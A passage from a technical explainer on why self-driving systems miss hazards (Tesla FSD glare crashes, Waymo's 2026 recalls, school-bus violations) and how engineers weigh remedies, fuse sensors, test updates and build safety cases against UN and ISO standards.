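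These crashes closely resemble the example of the stopped hatchback in low sun, but the record does not establish why FSD missed the vehicles. The images may have been as blank as the white patch in that example, or they may have shown a faint outline that a better-trained model could have used. NHTSA has published no images from the crashes, so an engineer can record that FSD missed a vehicle and that the monitor failed or warned too late, but has to leave the cause of the miss open.

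Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, since an earlier warning might affect a crash without preventing it. The analysis suggests that most of the known crashes would have happened in much the same way with the update. Three out of nine is also not a reliable estimate of how often the update would help. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, which they aren't, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

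There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Tesla says that drivers must actively supervise FSD, and adds in a footnote on its website that the system does not make the car autonomous. It made a much bolder claim on an earnings call in April 2025, when it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. Reading the raw photon counts could avoid contrast losses in the camera's image processing. But it could not restore a saturated pixel or remove scattered sunlight, so the claim that it eliminates the degradation is hard to believe without test results.

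According to Jalopnik, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the removal of radar by writing that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Radar could have helped detect a stopped car only if the software kept echoes from stationary objects. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that radar had safety benefits, but the agency has not published the document.

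Several other requests in the July letter concern the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct and incorrect results. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Musk's that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the analysis or announced a recall.

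### Waymo's recalls in 2026

A recall at Waymo does not involve customers taking cars to a garage. The company owns its robotaxis and can change their software or restrict where they drive within hours. Press reports disagree about the dates and sizes of its recalls, partly because several dates belong to each one. The most reliable figures are these:

| Subject | NHTSA number | Date | Vehicles |
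|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 26E026 | Filing of 6 May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Freeway construction zones | 26E035 | Filing of 17 June, amended 2 July | 3,871 |
| School-bus remedy (a query, not a recall) | RQ26006 | Opened 6 November | 2,895 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 26E086 | Filed 19 November | 4,488 |
| Manually directed traffic | 26E087 | Filed 19 November | 4,488 |

The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* dates the flood recall to 30 April. That may be the day Waymo first notified NHTSA, since a recall's report date can be earlier than the date on its filing. For the construction-zone recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026) gives a report date of 12 June, five days before the date on the filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for the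 November recalls. The Machine Record, a register of press reports, attributes an earlier count of 3,871 to a single article. That count is the same as the June figure and was probably carried over from it.

### The car that detected the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) that the car detected potentially untraversable water and continued at reduced speed. According to The Washington Times (2026), the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, and nobody was hurt.

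The car detected the water and responded to it, but inadequately, so perception alone is not to blame. Waymo describes the defect in the same way, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water but not stop. The word "potentially" leaves open whether the car estimated the depth correctly and followed a poor rule, or was unsure of the depth and slowed as a compromise. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank.

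The first remedy doesn't resolve this either. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that might flood. This shrank the operational design domain but didn't change how the car responds to water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

The construction-zone filing lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure, so the Bay Area events could have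 involved either or both.

In NHTSA's earlier version of the filing, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements. In the July version, Waymo reported that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed down when the car might be in one. Because the update changed both perception and planning, its effect could not have been used to tell the two causes apart. All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

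Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing the new filing, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo restricted its operations on 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. California barred the cars from its freeways in mid-November, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's statement that the incidents arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on the remedy.

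The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the software had not properly maintained the order to stop while the officer was out of view. The company knew of no other collision with this cause, and it finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

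As in Tempe, perception had the essential information at one moment, and the system failed to use it a few seconds later. A better camera in the same position would not have seen through the crossing traffic. The car lacked the knowledge that an officer's order remains valid until the officer changes it, and a test with single images of hand signals would never have revealed that gap.

### Did the school-bus remedy work?

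NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025. In December, Waymo acknowledged in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) that its cars could stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. The company explained that its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and could determine that the car was in the bus's way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo as saying that the sensors remained fully functional. On this account, the car recognised the bus but applied the wrong rule to it.

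Waymo completed the software fix on 17 November 2025, but the Austin school district told CBS News that the company had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Some accounts date the query to 9 November, when Reuters reported it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, whereas the recall covered 3,067, according to the NTSB.

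Most of the incidents came after the fix, but whether that means the fix failed depends on how long each period was. The faulty software first appeared on 20 August 2025, so the period before the fix lasted only about 13 weeks. If there were 30 violations in those weeks and 35 in the next 35 school weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The real numbers are unavailable because the total is hidden in the public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end the violations.

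Waymo responds in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation, and the period includes the summer holidays.

The later incidents may also have different causes. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a second-hand account, attributes one from January to a remote human assistant who wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If this is right, a count of violations includes human mistakes as well as software ones, and retraining the model would not prevent the human ones. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately.

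### Why the counts don't give failure rates

A single well-documented crash can prove that a failure is possible with real sensors on a real road, which no simulation can do. It can also reveal a hazard that teams should add to their hazard tables. Before May 2026, few teams would have listed crossing traffic hiding an officer who had ordered the car to stop. But public records mostly lack the information needed to calculate crashes per car or compare one company's total with another's.

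The first missing piece of data is exposure, meaning how far the cars drove with FSD on and how much of that was in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas is about three per million cars, but without exposure data this rate doesn't show how often FSD crashes in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and for whether each car had an active FSD subscription, but this would not separate miles driven in poor visibility from the rest. For school buses, the natural measure of exposure is the number of stopped buses a car meets, which can't be worked out from total mileage.

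Agencies also learn of incidents in very inconsistent ways. They learned of two of the nine Tesla crashes from the manufacturer, and of the rest from mandatory crash reports or the press. The Waymo investigation began with a television station's video, and school officials then reported many of the other cases. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought more incidents were likely, given how much the fleet drove. Once officials start looking for violations, they will probably find more, even if the cars behave no worse.

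The software also changes. Waymo's June filing lists 13 closed-lane events in 38 days, when 3,871 cars were affected, and its November reports list 11 in 40 days, with 4,488 cars affected. As a rough comparison, that is a fall of about 27% per car. The fall should not be credited to the June update, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, mentions "other events" that it does not list, and may have counted different things in the two filings. Seven of the 13 events also happened on one day in one region, so they may be a single failure repeated by seven cars. The numbers are also small enough that chance alone could easily produce the difference.

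The size of a recall is a poor measure of danger. Waymo described one encounter with a flooded road and recalled 3,791 cars, because they all ran software with the same weakness. Tesla had recalled no cars over reduced visibility when NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that problem, which by then included nine crashes. Comparing the two companies' crashes is also misleading, because a Tesla driver can brake when FSD fails to detect a car, while an empty Waymo has nobody to do this. Many of these interventions by Tesla drivers presumably leave no public record.

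Waymo argues that its overall record is far better than that of human drivers, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes in the cities where it operates. NPR notes that independent analyses support the general claim. The recalls are consistent with it, because a fleet can have few serious crashes overall and still respond badly to floods or police officers. These situations make up so little of its mileage that even a dangerous weakness in handling them would barely change the overall crash rate.

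## Choosing a remedy and judging the remaining risk

Public records rarely reveal why a car failed, but its maker has the full logs and can repeat the approach with a cleaner measurement or a retrained model. Once the maker knows the cause, it can choose a remedy to match:

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost | Failure it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement lost information | Better or additional sensors | Hardware, calibration, computing | Phantom obstacles, conflicting reports |
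| The model lacks knowledge | New data or corrected labels | Collection, labelling, retesting | Errors in scenes the old model handled |
| The planner responds badly | New planning rules or training | Simulation and track tests | Needless or late braking |
| Nobody can yet control the cause | Narrower operational design domain | Lost service | Cars caught outside their limits |

Radar is a suitable remedy for the white patch if its software keeps echoes from stationary objects, but it will not fix a planner that does not respond to clearly visible vehicles.

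New training data are a suitable remedy for the turbine transporter case. They can also help with glare if the image still contains enough information, as retraining on corrupted images did for the Volkswagen. A team may also want a larger network, but Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that deeper networks, though generally more accurate, need more computation. If the larger network takes 100 milliseconds longer per image, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 2 metres before it can react.

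Planner changes need no new hardware, but they often trade one error for another, as Uber's rule against needless emergency braking did in Tempe.

If a team can't yet fix the sensors, the model or the planner, it can keep the car out of dangerous conditions, as Waymo did with flooded roads. Low sun is easier to exclude than fog because it is predictable. But excluding it would keep cars off the road during part of the rush hour for some of the year, when sunrise and sunset fall at those times. A car delayed on its way home would still need a safe way to drive or stop in glare.

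### When sensors fail together

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. Its benefit depends on how the software handles disagreement between them. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a stopped vehicle on 1% of approaches, and each report a phantom vehicle on 0.1% of approaches where the road is empty. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle, it misses only 0.01% of vehicles but brakes for phantoms about twice as often as it would with one sensor. If the car brakes only when both agree, it almost never brakes for phantoms but misses about 2% of vehicles.

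Even a small shared cause removes most of the benefit. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a condition that blinds both, the chance that both miss the vehicle is

0.1% + (0.9%)² = 0.108%

which is nearly eleven times the figure for independent errors. The shared condition could be a splash of mud or a failed power supply. It could also be a knowledge gap. If labellers marked road rollers as background in the data from both sensors, a third sensor trained on the same labels won't help.

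### Weighting sensors by predicted variance

A fusion network can learn to rely less on damaged data. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* presents such a network, VG-SAF, for one camera and one lidar. During training, software damages the data and records the damage to each pixel as a number M between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict a variance that rises with the damage:

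target variance = variance for clean data × e^(αM)

With α = 3, which the method uses for most of its outputs, a destroyed pixel should get about 20 times the variance of a clean one. The network then multiplies the features from each part of the scene by

weight = trust in the sensor × e^(−η × variance)

where η is a positive number learned in training. A patch of mud therefore loses most of its influence while the rest of the image stays useful. The trust values for the two sensors add up to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15.

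The researchers tested VG-SAF in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, and kept the same kind of damage for the whole of each route. The table gives average driving scores out of 100 over three runs:

| Network | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
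| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF beat TransFuser by 8.5 to 13.7 points. Scores varied by about five to seven points between runs, so with three runs each, none of these gains would pass a standard significance test by itself, though all three favor VG-SAF. The scores are also low. With both sensors damaged, VG-SAF completed 87% of the route on average, but infractions cut its score by more than half.

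The researchers also tested the network with the weighting switched off. With about half of the data from both sensors damaged, the median error in the planned path was about 1.3 metres without weighting and 0.3 metres with it. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the network had learned to plan with the weighting on.

Trust weights that add up to 1 can't show that both sensors are unreliable. As the data from both sensors got worse, the weight on the lidar fell but the weight on the camera rose. VG-SAF has a separate output for overall uncertainty, which a safety controller could use to slow the car. The method also barely reacted to shifted colours, and it has not been tried on a real vehicle. Like simpler checks of sensor quality, it can't be expected to flag a turbine blade in a sharp image.

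### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Supporters of camera-only cars argue that cameras are cheap enough to put on every car sold, which also gives the maker a large fleet for collecting training data. Road signs, signals and lane markings are designed for human eyes, and people drive mainly by sight. With one kind of sensor, the software doesn't have to resolve conflicts between camera and radar readings.

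The VG-SAF experiment slightly supports this last argument. When the camera was damaged, adding undamaged lidar data at equal weight lowered the score from 18.4 to 14.7, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. TransFuser scored 32.1 with the same two sensors, so how the software combines them matters a great deal.

The best argument for using several kinds of sensor is that training cannot recover the image of a vehicle from saturated pixels. Lidar and radar also measure distance directly, and a check based on their data can reveal an obstacle that the camera network doesn't recognise. The extra hardware is easier to afford on a robotaxi, which can spread the cost over many paid trips. People also hit stopped cars in low sun, which weakens the argument that cameras are enough because humans drive by sight.

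A camera-only car could handle the white patch safely if it slowed enough to stop within the distance it can see, so the dispute is partly about how fast the car should drive in bad conditions. The case for a second kind of sensor seems stronger for driverless service at normal speed in low sun.

### Checking an update before release

Whatever the remedy, the team has to test the changed system again:

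1. Replay the old failures. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer matches what the car would see, so the team has to continue the test in simulation. It should also keep some of these failures out of training.
2. Look for regressions, which are failures that the old version did not have. Suppose the old model missed the vehicle in 100 of 10,000 recorded approaches and the new one misses it in 80. The update may have fixed 20 cases, or it may have fixed 60 and broken 40.
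3. Compare the old and new networks on scenes that the old one handled correctly. They should agree there and differ on the failures that the update was meant to fix.
4. Set the runtime monitor's thresholds again, because a retrained network may produce different uncertainty scores for the same image.

For step 3, the team has to define agreement. Two classifiers might count as equivalent if they always choose the same top class, even if they rank the other classes differently. For steering, the team might allow a difference of up to one degree. Testing checks agreement only on the inputs the team chooses. Formal verification can prove agreement for every input within a defined range, but it's hard to apply to networks as large as those in modern cars.

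Even if the old and new networks are proven to choose the same label, a safety guarantee for the old one may not hold for the new one. Suppose the planner brakes when the probability of "vehicle" exceeds 0.75. If the old network gives the hatchback 0.80 and the new one gives it 0.60, both choose "vehicle", but only the old network makes the car brake.

Small steering differences can also add up during driving. In a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase, a constant half-degree difference at the front wheels is within the one-degree tolerance, but at 20 m/s it would move the car about 65 centimetres sideways in one second and 2.6 metres in two if nothing corrected it. If the old network misclassified turbine blades as roadside, a new network that matches its outputs has the same gap.

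### What 3 million miles can show

Suppose a fleet drives without a single event of some kind, such as a serious crash. If events occur independently at a constant rate of one per million miles, the chance of driving n million miles without one is e^(−n). Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

so about 3 million miles without an event are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million. One event raises the required distance to about 4.7 million miles. For a target of one event per 100 million miles, close to the US rate of road deaths, the fleet needs 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day take 300 days to cover even the first 3 million, and their software will probably change several times before then.

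A software update breaks the assumption of a constant rate because the new version may fail more or less often. Moving to a new city can also break it, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the car has 40 events per million miles in low sun and 0.1 elsewhere. If low sun makes up 1% of its miles, the overall rate is 0.5 per million, which meets the target. In a city where low sun makes up 5%, the rate is 2.1.

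The total also gives little evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of the 3 million miles were in low sun, the fleet drove only 30,000 miles in that condition, and seeing no events over that distance rules out only rates above 100 per million miles. Events may not be independent, because every car runs the same software. For example, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on one day.

Judging the remaining risk also requires detailed logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows or stops a manoeuvre. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, an assessor can't tell missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad find that reliability claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative. A safe outcome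 after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so the assessor also has to work out what would have happened without it.

### Reusing old evidence

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving old miles partial weight after a change, whereas companies often count all of them or none. Its example is a car that stays in the same city with the same software but moves from winter to summer driving, where the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%.

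The assessor states a few beliefs in advance, including 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The method then computes the lowest confidence across all probability distributions that fit these beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios without a failure would give.

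This is much better than treating the old evidence as either worthless or fully valid. But the result depends on the 90% confidence figure, which the shares of adverse scenarios support but do not determine. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An assessor would find 90% confidence even harder to justify for a retrained network, which may have regressed in ways that weather statistics would not reveal.

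### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It supports each claim with evidence. For the stopped hatchback, part of one might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training data cover stopped vehicles in low sun | Count of separate approaches, label audit | Most approaches come from one road |
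| Perception reports the vehicle in time | Track tests, simulation with measured errors | Misses last longer on the road than in the model |
| The car slows when glare blinds the camera | Monitor tests at several levels of glare | The warning comes too late to slow down |
| Road conditions match the tests | Field monitoring | Low sun is more common than assumed |

The third column matters because a team that looks only for supporting evidence can usually find some. Salako and Muhammad describe *Assurance 2.0*, an approach to safety cases that requires teams to address such "defeaters" explicitly. For machine learning, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls for evidence about data quality, robustness and performance in varied conditions.

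The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600. Underwriters Laboratories published its second edition in 2022. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard as non-prescriptive, meaning that it requires an evidence-based argument but leaves the choice of methods to the company. This flexibility suits new technology, but it makes the result depend heavily on how critically reviewers examine the argument.

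A United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must submit a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also monitor the cars in use and report significant safety events.

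The rules are not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice starts a six-month period for objections to Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale. That period can't end before late January 2027. The United States voted for a parallel version that binds a country only once that country makes its own rules. A European Union regulation already requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks (EUR-Lex).

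*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) warns that an update sent months after approval can change how a car brakes or steers, and that UN rules on managing updates only partly address this risk. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a way to avoid re-approving updated AI models, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers could then release fixes faster, but safety would depend more on their own regression tests.

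### The dispute over numerical targets

ISO 21448 uses an acceptance criterion to state what level of risk is reasonable and a validation target to show that the system meets that criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how a team derives the criterion from a benchmark, such as human crash rates, and then turns it into tests with clear pass thresholds.

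Suppose the team accepts one collision with a stopped vehicle in low sun per 10 million miles, and the car meets such a vehicle once every 10,000 miles. Then at most one encounter in 1,000 may end in a collision. To show this at 95% confidence, the team must observe about 3,000 representative approaches without a collision. If such encounters are five times as common in another city, the team needs about 15,000.

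A target like this is useful because a system can fail it, whereas a general claim that a car is "careful" is much harder to test. But the UN rules set no single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply the human-driver standard, and no single approach is presumed better. Two companies could therefore pass with quite different levels of risk.

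Targets for the trained model are more doubtful. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" without defining it, and that earlier research had not examined whether a target met under one condition is met under another. A lidar detector that finds 99% of vehicles in clear air may find far fewer in fog. Nolte and colleagues add that ISO/PAS 8800 does not connect a model's scores to the safety of the whole vehicle.

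Xu and colleagues prefer to set limits on the behaviour of the whole system and then work out how imperfect its parts can be. One of their tools limits how many computations in a row can finish late. The same kind of limit would suit missed detections. Allowing no more than 12 missed frames in a row within 60 metres relates more directly to avoiding the hatchback than requiring at least 90% of frames to be correct, but the team would still have to show that the car meets this limit in low sun.
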